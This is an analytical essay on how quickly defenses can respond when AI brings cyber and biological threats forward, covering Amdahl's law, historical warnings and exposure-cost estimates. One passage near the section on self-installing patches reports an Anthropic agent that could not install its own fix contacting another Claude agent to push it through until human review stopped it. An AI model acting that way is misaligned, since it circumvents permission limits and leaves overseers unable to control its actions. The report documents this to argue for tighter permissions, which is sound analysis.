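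The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue for resilience over nonproliferation, which they consider brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models cheaper to train could defeat nonproliferation and leave a country that had relied on it with few other defenses. Governments might have to license AI models, restrict open weights and decide what researchers may publish to keep it working, which would burden companies and scientists who had harmed nobody.

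In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence that resilience works also comes from software. For years, anyone could download automated tools that find software flaws at a superhuman scale. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own code. That is a good precedent for software like Firefox, but not for a pump controller that nobody can patch. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk, and that the US government is bad at the lawmaking, funding and coordination that resilience needs. Many of the same steps make a defense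 calendar-bound, so their preferred policy is slowest for the systems that most need it.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that resilience should come first if nonproliferation can gain only a few months. Under the exposure model, too, only hardening can close the window, but those months are worth more than their argument suggests. A hospital that can't replace its scanners before 2029 is spared six months of exposure if an attack tool arrives six months later. The delay helps only against attackers who have no other source for the tool, and it does no good if the hospital uses it as an excuse to postpone the replacement.

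The two camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time. The two camps still disagree about how long governments can hold a capability back and how much freedom is worth giving up to do so.

### Attackers have slow steps too

Attackers who use a model to write attack code still have to choose targets, recruit people they can trust and move the money. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank broke into its network in early 2015 but did not send their fraudulent payment orders until February 2016. In the meantime, accomplices opened accounts at a bank in Manila to receive the money. The orders came to almost $1 billion, but banks stopped most of the transfers, and the thieves got away with $81 million.

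A biological attack has more of these steps. Kapoor and Narayanan list obtaining materials, getting access to specialized equipment and learning practical laboratory skills. Each one takes time and gives the police or a supplier a chance to notice.

These delays might explain why GLM-5.3 had no visible effect at first. Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6. This is weak evidence that the model is safe, because its weights had been available for less than six weeks. Attacks are also hard to attribute, because someone who runs a model on a private machine leaves no record with its developer, and a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

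In the exposure model, such delays postpone usable attacks but don't necessarily reduce the effect of an early release. If a gang needs four months to prepare after it gets a model, a release that comes three months early still brings its attacks forward by three months. But a group that is already equipping a laboratory and needs another year to finish gains nothing from getting a model in month 3 instead of month 9, unless the model helps it finish faster.

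AI may also shorten some of these steps. A criminal can use a generated face to open a bank account, and a beginner can use a model to work through laboratory problems. As Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, attackers also don't have to go through the slow process by which a large organization adopts a new tool.

### Four earlier warnings

Defenders have had plenty of warning before, and four cases show what they did with it.

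**The year 2000 problem** had a date that nobody could dispute. Programmers had written years with two digits to save storage, so many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer was warning about this in the 1970s, but most large organizations did little until the second half of the 1990s. In February 1998, the US government counted about 35 percent of its most important systems as ready. The figure reached 61 percent that November and 92 percent by the end of March 1999, the government's own deadline.

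Few serious failures followed. Critics have argued that much of the work was unnecessary, since countries that did far less also had few problems. Even if they are right, the case shows that organizations can change old systems quickly when they all face the same fixed date. It also suggests that an earlier date would have made them start earlier, as long as they knew it several years ahead.

WannaCry shows that defenders may not act on a warning that has no date. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, hackers published the attack code in April, and the worm struck in May. England's health service had sent its hospitals two alerts about the patch. The attack still disrupted about a third of the country's health trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was free.

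Even the damage from WannaCry did not make everyone patch. Six weeks later, the NotPetya attack spread partly through the same flaw and caused greater losses, though it also used stolen passwords and could therefore infect patched machines. In England, the government promised the health service new money and a move to Windows 10, but two years later about three quarters of the health service's computers still ran Windows 7. The health service had set its target date for the move to match Microsoft's planned end of normal support for Windows 7 in January 2020.

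**The payment card liability shift**, which Visa announced in 2011, meant that from October 2015 an American shop without a chip reader would generally bear the cost when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Shops had been slow to accept chip cards, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. Only about 390,000 American shops had working chip readers when the rule took effect. Four years later 3.7 million did, about 80 percent of the total. Liability got most of the industry to act, but many shops started late despite four years' notice.

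Gas stations, the slowest defenders, got more time because replacing the card readers in fuel pumps was expensive. Their deadline moved from 2017 to 2020 and then to 2021.

In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target. Target then sped up its $100 million chip card program by more than six months, moving faster than the rule required. The deadline for the rest of the industry did not change.

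**Post-quantum migration** has official deadlines, but nobody knows when the threat will arrive. NIST asked for new encryption methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. Adoption since then has been fastest where a few companies could make the change through automatic updates. Google turned on post-quantum protection for Chrome's web connections in 2024, and by October 2025 more than half of the human web traffic handled by the network company Cloudflare used it. Adoption has been much slower for digital certificates, industrial equipment and old business software, because each owner has to act.

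This case includes something close to an early threat. In May 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that breaking a common type of encryption key would take fewer than a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, down from 20 million in a 2019 estimate. A month later, the EU published a roadmap with target dates of the end of 2030 for high-risk systems and 2035 for most others, much like the dates other governments were already using. Officials had written most of the roadmap before they could have considered the new estimate, so it is not an entirely fair test of whether they would act on it.

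### The reactions of 2026

Software makers responded quickly to Mythos Preview. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks released unusually large numbers of fixes within weeks, and the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems. This was far faster than the response to most earlier warnings, but the companies had the model itself and could see the flaws in their own products. How quickly their customers installed the fixes is still unknown, because Verizon's latest figures end before Mythos Preview appeared.

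The government's response took longer to reach working systems. CISA issued its stricter patching directive in June, two months after the announcement, and gave agencies until December 7 to adopt the new timelines. Attackers will have had GLM-5.3 for 101 days by then, so even this fast administrative measure will come too late to cover the whole period of danger.

In biosecurity, the warning led to agreement before any law was passed. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the June open letter, which the think tanks IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation organized. Its supporters, who ranged from the heads of major AI companies to AI skeptics, called the evidence about present danger "genuinely mixed" but thought AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. They wanted Congress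 to act during the current session, which ends in early January.

Congress still has not required screening. The White House policy that followed in November was already 15 months overdue, so the letter can't have been its main cause. At most, the letter made it harder to abandon a policy already under way.

### What response share do these cases suggest?

A deadline can speed up a defense without making defenders respond when a threat arrives early. The response share measures how many months sooner defenders finish for each month sooner the threat arrives. Suppose a regulator requires hospitals to replace certain equipment by 2030, and attackers then get a tool for exploiting it six months earlier than expected. If the regulator keeps the date and hospitals still work toward it, the response share is zero, even though the deadline does a lot of good. If the regulator makes the deadline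 three months earlier and hospitals meet it, the response share is 0.5.

Liability gives owners a reason to speed up their defenses before any official revises a deadline, because when they have to pay for the damage, an earlier threat costs them money earlier. How much they can speed up still depends on suppliers, budgets and staff.

The ranges below are rough judgments from the cases, with each one describing a whole sector unless the table states otherwise.

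| What defenders face | Plausible response share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A warning without a date or penalty | 0 to 0.2 | Hospitals ignored alerts before WannaCry |
| Serious harm to others | 0 to 0.3 | NotPetya followed WannaCry within weeks |
| An official deadline | 0, unless officials move it | The chip card date did not change after the Target theft |
| Liability for losses | 0.2 to 0.5 | Most shops switched, but many did so late |
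| A known threat date, years ahead | 0.5 to 1 | Agencies concentrated their work before 2000 |
| Harm to one organization that controls its own defense | 0.5 to 1 | Target brought its program forward |

AI threats rarely come with a known date, and the owners of slow defenses often don't bear most of the losses. A response share between 0 and 0.3 is therefore a reasonable assumption for most calendar-bound defenses, rising to perhaps 0.5 where owners are liable or regulators revise their deadlines. The share can be close to 1 for a company that starts when a threat appears and can do all the work itself.

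None of these cases yields a precise response share, because nobody knows when the threat or the defense would otherwise have arrived. Target is the clearest example. It finished about six months early, which recovered all of the threat's advance if the criminals struck six months sooner than they otherwise would have, but only a quarter if they struck two years sooner.

In the year 2000 case, the threat never moved, so the range for that case is an inference from how organizations behaved as a fixed date approached. In other cases, several causes acted at once. For example, American shops bought chip readers because of the liability rule, publicity about thefts, and the normal replacement of old terminals. These cases are also famous, while less dramatic warnings that nobody acted on have left few records, so the true response share may often be lower than these examples suggest.

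## How much of the delay can AI remove?

AI can remove most of the delay when one organization owns the software, can test it automatically and installs the fixes itself. It removes much less when a defense has to wait for a budget, a law, a delivery or millions of customers to act. The claim that these defenses take years regardless of AI is therefore too strong for some of them. Identifying which ones requires splitting each defense into its steps.

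### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. Amdahl was writing about computers with many processors, but the rule applies to any job whose steps follow one another. If F is the number of months that AI can't shorten, A the number that it can, and s the speedup, the job takes

T = F + A/s

The table applies this to a water utility that needs 24 months to replace its pump controllers. The numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.

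| Step | Months now | Months with a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the equipment and writing the specification | 2 | 0.2 |
| Drafting the tender and comparing bids | 1 | 0.1 |
| Programming and testing the new controllers | 3 | 0.3 |
| Waiting for the yearly budget | 8 | 8 |
| Bidding period and contract | 3 | 3 |
| Manufacture and delivery | 4 | 4 |
| Installation during planned stops | 3 | 3 |
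| Total | 24 | 18.6 |

AI can speed up only the first three steps, which take 6 of the 24 months. Making those steps ten times faster would cut the total to 18.6 months, and an unlimited speedup would cut it to 18. After the tenfold speedup, the utility would therefore gain more from changing its procedures than from a better model. Turning one of the 18 fixed months into work that AI does ten times faster would save 0.9 months, while infinitely fast AI would save only 0.6.

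The result depends almost entirely on how much of the time AI can speed up. If AI could make 18 of the 24 months of work go ten times faster, the total would fall to 7.8 months. The EPA's 41-month replacement of an outdated system may be closer to this case, since much of that kind of work is programming. If programming and testing took half of the time, the same speedup would cut the project to less than 23 months.

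Saving time on one step can also shorten a real schedule by more or less than that amount. If the utility finishes its specification seven weeks early, it may gain a whole year by getting its request in before this year's budget deadline, but it gains nothing if the request still misses the deadline. When two steps run side by side, shortening the quicker one doesn't shorten the schedule.

### Where AI has already shortened the work

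The fastest repairs so far have come from organizations working on their own code. Mozilla, for example, made 271 fixes for a single Firefox release. Anthropic reported in May that companies using Claude Security, a tool that scans a firm's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. Open-source maintainers have since patched only about 100 a month of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of companies or the severity of the 2,100 flaws. But it convincingly attributes the difference to the companies being able to fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

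Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is weaker evidence because EconoTimes doesn't report over what period the fixes were made or what share of them AI wrote.

AI has also made it practical to replace whole programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. They converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year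 or two, so the rewrite went roughly three to seven times as fast with fewer people. Rust prevents many memory errors of the kind that Claude found in Firefox, so a rewrite like this can remove many of these errors at once.

Security teams used to dread such projects. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, recalls that fixing a systemic flaw meant asking every department for some of its engineers' time over several quarters. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, he says Claude now converts tens of thousands of lines of code in days.

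In all these cases one organization owned the code, could decide to change it, and could test the result. Rewriting is a good task for AI partly because the old program shows what the new one should do, and automated tests can compare the two thousands of times a day. GitHub and Anthropic also run much of their software on computers they control, and Mozilla can send updates straight to its users.

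### What older systems lack

A hospital that owns an infusion pump usually has none of these advantages. Even if AI could write a patch in an hour, the hospital would have no right, or no safe way, to install it.

Old government systems often have a single owner, but they may lack tests. Sometimes nobody knows exactly what a program from the 1970s is supposed to do, even though people rely on it. AI can help by reading the code and recording how the program responds to thousands of inputs, which would make replacing it faster and less risky. These records may still miss a rule that applies only in leap years or to a dozen pensioners, so the agency would probably run both systems side by side for months before turning off the old one.

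Open-source software often has good tests, but no single owner controls its installation. Writing the patch is clearly not the main delay here. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic attaches a candidate patch to a report when its tools can produce one, and agrees with each project on a pace the maintainers can sustain. By November 2, according to Anthropic, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the company's 5,087 reports and patched 629, so at least 3,000 acknowledged reports did not yet have a released fix.

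AI could help a company add passkey logins to old programs that accept only a password. But consumer services that already offer passkeys have largely finished the engineering, and more programming won't get their remaining customers to register.

### Review as a movable limit

Some steps are slow only because an organization has decided that a person must do them. Clinton writes that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude writes about 80 percent of what the company merges. Once most developers ran several AI agents at a time, the company could move only as fast as people could review code. Clinton cites Amdahl's law to explain why security reviews also had to speed up.

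Anthropic responded by having several specialized AI agents review each change and reserving human review for regulated or critical code. Some of its codebases still require a person to approve every change. Elsewhere, people check a sample of the automatic approvals, with more attention to riskier changes. The share of changes that received a substantive comment rose from 16 to 54 percent. In terms of Amdahl's law, the company moved part of its review from F to A.

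This is a counterexample to the idea of a fixed human limit, but Clinton's employer sells the model that does the reviewing. More comments also don't prove better security. Anthropic estimates that its new reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and missed the rest.

### Checking DNA customers

The tenfold saving that IFP cites for customer checks at DNA suppliers comes from *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). The study used 41 customer profiles based on real researchers, each with a simulated order for a dangerous sequence. The screener had to check where the customer worked, whether the institution did life-science research and whether the email address belonged to it, as well as search sanctions lists and look for earlier work that would explain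 the order.

Two of the paper's coauthors served as the human baseline. They took 15.6 minutes per customer, which costs $14.04 at $54 an hour. The best AI system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to research and sanctions databases, took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18, including a person's decision on the order. It correctly decided whether to raise a concern 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for the two people. With only 41 profiles, the difference in accuracy isn't meaningful, but the savings in time and money are too large to be chance.

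About $1.08 of the $1.18 pays for the human decision. AI already does the rest for 10 cents, so even a free model would cut the cost by less than a tenth. To save more, companies would have to give up the human decision, which Acelas and colleagues advise against.

The study covers the easier part of the job, because it leaves out the cost of writing to a customer for a biosafety certificate or a grant letter and then checking the answer. Acelas and colleagues cite another estimate of £73 for checking the customer behind a flagged order, more than five times their own figure for manual work. This follow-up may explain much of the difference. The customers in the main test were honest, but in a small extra test with a fabricated company, 8 of 10 AI configurations confused it with a real Belgian firm that had almost the same name and web address. Someone planning an attack would try this kind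 of trick. The models date from before November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Cheaper checks remove one of the suppliers' reasons for not screening. They do little to shorten the delay, because governments caused the two decades of it, not the quarter of an hour that each search takes. IFP expects the lower cost to increase adoption but still thinks wide coverage needs legal mandates.

### When attackers speed up too

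Amdahl's law covers only the defenders' work, but AI also speeds up attacks. In a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write and test exploits for newly published flaws. The first break-in took less than four hours, and the campaign reached at least 440 installations in 48 countries, according to a report cited by Cosandal and colleagues.

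Their October 2026 model of flaws and attackers shows what can happen when both sides get faster. New flaws appear at random. Defenders discover each one after a random delay, add it to a queue, and patch flaws one at a time in the order of discovery. Meanwhile, attackers find the flaw, and each attacker draws in others until defenders finish patching it. The table defines the symbols and gives the paper's example, in which AI doubles the abilities of both sides. The unit of time is arbitrary, so it can stand for a week.

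| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | New flaws per week | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| δ_d | Weekly rate at which defenders discover a given flaw | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| μ | Flaws that defenders can patch per week | 1 | 2 |
| λ | New attackers that each active attacker draws in per week | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| λ₀ | Attackers who arrive by themselves per week | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| θ | Weekly rate at which an active attacker exploits the flaw and leaves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
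| κ = λ − θ | Growth rate of the attacker population | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| μ − γ | Effective patching rate | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The effective patching rate is lower than μ because new flaws keep using up capacity. In the baseline, defenders need four weeks on average to discover a flaw (1/δ_d) and another five to get it through the queue and patch it (1/(μ − γ)).

The expected number of exploits per flaw, D, is finite only if κ is smaller than both δ_d and μ − γ. In that case

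D = (θλ₀/κ) × [(g − 1)/κ − 1/(μ − γ) − 1/δ_d]

where g = δ_d(μ − γ) / [(μ − γ − κ)(δ_d − κ)]. In the baseline g is 10, the bracket comes to 60 − 5 − 4 = 51, and multiplying by two thirds gives 34 exploits per flaw.

After the doubling, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.55, faster than the rate at which defenders discover flaws (0.5). The expected number of exploits becomes infinite even though patching is now effectively six times as fast, because discovery has replaced patching as the limit. The average is infinite because a few flaws stay hidden for a very long time while attackers multiply, not because attackers exploit every flaw without end.

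The arithmetic is right, but the dramatic result depends on keeping θ fixed, which assumes that AI helps attackers recruit each other twice as fast without helping them carry out the attack any faster. If θ also doubles, κ is only 0.3 and the expected number of exploits falls to about 6.6, far below the baseline of 34. If new flaws also appear twice as fast, for example because AI writes more code, every rate has doubled, so the expected number returns to 34 and everything happens in half the time. The model therefore doesn't show that equal progress generally favors attackers.

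A variation that the paper doesn't work through fits calendar-bound defenses better. In this variation, AI speeds up the attackers in every respect, including θ, and speeds up discovery by any amount, but patching stays at its old rate because of change windows and approvals. The attackers' growth rate then passes the effective patching rate of 0.2 once they are a third faster than before. Beyond that point, better discovery can't keep the average finite.

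But faster patching can help more than Amdahl's law suggests. Doubling the patching rate μ in the example cuts the average time for queueing and patching from 5 weeks to 0.83, because most of that time was spent waiting behind other flaws. A delay that looks fixed to the person waiting may be a backlog that a faster worker would clear. This is a good reason for optimism about delays caused by shortages of reviewers and engineers, but not about delays set by a budget date or a yearly plant shutdown, since a shorter queue doesn't move those dates.

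Defenders who can move a fixed amount of capacity between discovery and patching do best in this model when δ_d equals μ − γ. Open-source software is far from that balance, since AI finds flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. The model also assumes a steady state, in which finding flaws sooner doesn't increase the number waiting for a patch. It therefore leaves out the backlog that a new AI model can create by finding years of old flaws at once.

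Attackers may also lose interest in a flaw after a while. In a second version of the model, each attacker's power to draw in others fades, and the expected number of exploits always stays finite. Cosandal and colleagues chose the rates in all these examples rather than estimating them from real attacks, so the condition for stability is more useful than any of the totals.

### Should patches install themselves?

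After AI has found a flaw and written the fix, approval and installation are often the largest remaining delay. Companies that sell security tools, such as Qualys, are the main advocates of automating these steps too.

Anthropic's security products still rely on people to review fixes. When the company introduced its code-scanning tool in February, it did not let the tool apply fixes because doing so could be dangerous, according to Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026). Developers had to approve every change. They still do, now that the tool uses the much stronger Mythos 5, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes Claude writing the smallest possible change, along with a test that would show if the flaw came back, for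 a team to review.

The main argument for caution is that a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. People wrote that update, and AI would let companies send out many more updates, which would create more chances for a similar mistake.

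Whether a company should test a patch before installing it depends on how fast attackers are. Assume that testing takes 30 days and catches every bad patch, that an untested patch has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage, and that an outage does as much harm as a break-in. If the daily risk of a break-in through the flaw is 1 in 10,000, waiting adds a 0.3 percent risk and is the better choice. If AI raises the daily risk to 1 in 1,000, waiting adds about 3 percent, and patching at once is better. For a water plant, where an outage could do far more harm than a typical break-in, waiting may still be right.

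Instead of testing a patch for a month, companies can install it on 1 percent of their machines, watch for a few hours and continue if nothing breaks. This works well for a thousand similar laptops but badly for a hospital's only MRI scanner. It also seems possible to automate some approvals without making systems less reliable. Clinton reports that the software company Intercom lets AI approve 19 percent of its code changes, and that it doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 percent. Intercom presumably automated its safest changes first, so the result may not hold for the other 81 percent.

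Automation also needs limits that the AI can't get around. One Anthropic agent investigates failures and can write a fix but can't install it. After a model upgrade, this agent contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push the fix through. A human review stopped the change. Clinton concluded that permissions have to cover which other agents an AI can reach, as well as what it can do itself.

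### The case for ordinary defenses

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argued in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* in September 2026 that fast automated attacks are old and that the defenses against them don't require AI. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds. Attackers who break into a company now take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine or a more powerful account, according to CrowdStrike figures he cites. That time was already falling before ChatGPT appeared.

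Hutchins criticizes AI that detects and responds to attacks, not AI that writes patches. The objection is Amdahl's law applied to delays of minutes, since faster detection doesn't shorten the steps that follow. If a company needs 30 minutes to lock the stolen accounts and isolate the infected machines, an average attacker will get away even if AI raises the alarm in a millisecond. In many companies, locking accounts and isolating machines takes days because several departments have to agree to it.

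Hutchins recommends setting up defenses in advance so that the attack fails. Windows can keep password data in a protected area that an intruder can't read, and it can give every machine a different administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to the others. Most office computers don't need to connect to each other directly, so those connections can be blocked. Where an alarm is almost never false, the software can cut off the machine immediately, without AI or a meeting. These measures help against any attacker, even one who gets in through an unknown flaw, because the attacker still has to move through the network.

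The weaker part of the argument is that AI attacks are too rare and expensive to matter much. Hutchins points out that Mythos Preview took over a simulated, undefended company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, at an estimated $8,000 to $42,000 per success. But the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and by July the leading American models were getting further. If the price of a given ability keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as it has on science and programming tests, then a year later the same success would cost $800 to $8,400. Attackers also used AI in a real operation, the PaperCut campaign.

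The advice doesn't depend on that forecast, and the protections in Windows are available today, but ordinary defenses can be slow to put in place too. Hutchins says executives avoid hardening their systems because they see it as expensive, time-consuming and disruptive, and buy monitoring instead. In an afternoon, AI can list every account that has too much access, but somebody still has to take that access away from colleagues who are using it and find out which of the company's old programs stop working.

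## What would a threat arriving six months earlier cost?

A threat that arrives six months early does no extra damage if the defense would have been ready anyway, but adds nearly six months of full damage if the defense has barely started. The estimates for each defense combine measured figures with assumptions, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. Two assumptions apply unless stated otherwise: attackers do harm at a constant rate, and defenders keep to their original schedule, so the response share is zero.

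### Software flaws

Suppose an organization faces 16 serious new flaws a year and takes 43 days to patch each, which are Verizon's medians for known exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers then get a tool that can exploit any such flaw as soon as it becomes public. If the tool arrives six months early, attackers can also use it on eight flaws that would otherwise have been published and patched before it existed. Each is open for 43 days, so the early arrival adds 344 days of exposure in total (8 × 43). Flaws published later are open for 43 days either way.

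Old flaws add far more exposure. Suppose a new AI model can find 4,500 of them and maintainers fix 100 a month, their recent pace. About 4,500 of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects have no known patch. If attackers get a comparable model after twelve months, 3,300 flaws are left, compared with 3,900 after six months. An average of 3,600 flaws are therefore open during the six added months, which adds 21,600 flaw-months and raises the total exposure by 40 percent.

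A flaw-month may cause very little damage, since attackers are known to have exploited hardly any of the flaws Anthropic found, and some of the 4,500 reports are probably false alarms.

### Equipment replaced over ten years

If owners replace their industrial controllers evenly over ten years, coverage rises by five percentage points every six months. If a threat arrives two and a half years into the program, 75 percent of the controllers are still unprotected, compared with 70 percent if it arrives after three years.

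The five-point difference understates the effect of the earlier arrival because, during the added six months, attackers can reach every controller that is still unprotected, not just the extra 5 percent. An average of 72.5 percent of controllers are unprotected during that period, so the earlier arrival adds the equivalent of 4.35 months of full exposure (6 × 0.725). The same shift would add much less late in the program. For example, moving the threat from year 8 to year 7.5 adds 1.35 months.

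Estimating the cost of exposure requires a harm rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 20 groups that each make 5 attempts a year, with a 10 percent success rate and $2 million of damage per success, would do $20 million of harm a year. A threat arriving six months early would then cost $7.25 million. If AI doubled the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate, the cost would be eight times as high, or $58 million. Compensating controls that stop 80 percent of attacks would reduce that to $11.6 million.

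Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven of their nine attack scenarios, and that no single factor explained most of the increase. Their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Nobody has a reliable harm rate for old industrial equipment.

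### DNA screening

The threat is an AI model that enables many more people to make a pandemic virus. The table compares three arrival dates under two assumptions about screening. In the middle column, the new US policy ends the danger when it takes full effect in October 2027. In the right-hand column, real protection begins only when 80 percent of suppliers screen. IFP set that target for 2030. Monrad and colleagues described 2030 in November as only three years away, so the column uses January 1, 2030.

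| Arrival of the threat | Exposure window if the US policy is enough | Exposure window if protection begins in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | 0 | 21 months |
| October 2027 | 0 | 27 months |
| April 2027 | 6 months | 33 months |

The right-hand column is closer to the truth, because the US policy leaves out private buyers and existing synthesis machines. In that column, each six months by which the threat arrives earlier adds six months of exposure. This would still be true if suppliers reached 80 percent in 2032, because an earlier threat adds time only at the beginning of the window. If the US policy were enough, moving the threat from April 2028 to October 2027 would add no exposure, but moving it another six months earlier would open a window.

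*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how dangerous that time would be, considering attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. If AI enabled an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help them plan an attack, the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent a year without further safeguards. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion.

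At that rate, a threat arriving six months early adds 6,000 expected deaths, equivalent to $50 billion. This average reflects an extra 0.43 percent chance of an epidemic that kills about 1.4 million people, and a 99.57 percent chance that the earlier arrival makes no difference.

A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives similar probabilities. In it, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Two safeguards lowered the second figure to 0.4 percent. Six months without them would therefore add about 0.43 percentage points of risk, the same as in Righetti's estimate.

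The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both results rest on expert judgment about an event that has never happened and because the institute helped Righetti run a survey. Screening was also only one of the two safeguards. The other, keeping the best models closed and resistant to misuse, would not help if someone had already released the weights.

### Authentication

Attackers can already fool voice login, so a new AI model can only make these attacks more common or more convincing. Americans reported losing $57 million to AI-linked impersonation of businesses and officials in 2025. If better voice and video tools doubled those losses and arrived six months early, they would cost victims an extra $28.5 million. If the tools doubled all $893 million of AI-linked losses, those six months would cost about $447 million. Reported losses already reflect whatever protection people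 have, so they don't need to be multiplied by the unprotected share.

When a threat is already present, a faster defense also prevents losses that would have happened without the advance. Suppose companies react to the better tools by finishing their new authentication three months sooner. If it stops these frauds completely, they avoid three months of losses at the doubled rate. That saves $28.5 million, which equals the cost of the advance. In practice, stronger logins would stop only some of these frauds, and companies have shown little sign of speeding up after past losses.

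### Which input matters most?

The next table shows a six-month advance in the biological threat under different harm rates and response shares, assuming that protection begins in 2030. The lowest harm rate comes from the six experts and five forecasters who reviewed Righetti's estimates, and the highest applies if AI also helps attackers find new viruses.

| Added deaths per year of exposure | Response share 0 | Response share 0.5 | Response share 1 |
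|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (median reviewer) | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 12,000 (Righetti) | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 48,000 (AI also finds new viruses) | 24,000 | 12,000 | 0 |

The answer depends most on the harm rate. Even without new viruses, Righetti's 90 percent range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, a factor of about 250. The British cost-benefit analysis that IFP cites implies that compulsory screening would prevent about £105 million of harm in Britain every six months. Multiplying by 30 to scale roughly from the British economy to the world's gives about £3 billion, less than a tenth of Righetti's central estimate of $50 billion. The comparison is loose because the British figure counts only the harm that screening would prevent.

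A response share of 0.5 also cuts the added exposure by half or slightly more in the other examples. If defenders run their whole schedule three months ahead, the old software flaws add 10,350 flaw-months instead of 21,600, and the industrial equipment adds 2.1 months of full exposure instead of 4.35. But past cases suggest a share between 0 and 0.3 for most slow defenses, which would remove less than a third of the added exposure. Only a share close to 1 would change the estimate more than the uncertainty about harm does.

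Much also depends on whether the defense will be ready first. A threat arriving six months earlier adds six months without protection if it was already going to precede the defense, but none if the defense is still ready in time. Forecasts of arrival dates have been poor. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, more than five years earlier than they expected.

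### One project and one week

Few research projects could bring a threat forward by six months. At Righetti's central rate, a project that brought the biological threat forward by a week would cause about 230 expected deaths, assuming nobody else was about to find the same method. If there were an 80 percent chance that another team would have published the method at the same time, the expected advance would fall to 1.4 days and the expected deaths to 46. That is roughly a 1 in 31,000 chance of causing an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened. Most AI research has no particular connection to biology and would cause far fewer expected deaths.

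Allowing for other teams' work is reasonable when judging one decision but can mislead a whole field. If two laboratories are about to publish the same dangerous method, each can truthfully say that withholding its paper alone would change nothing, even though together they could delay the method's release. A researcher who knows the other team should therefore ask what both could achieve by waiting.

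### Published estimates of what time is worth

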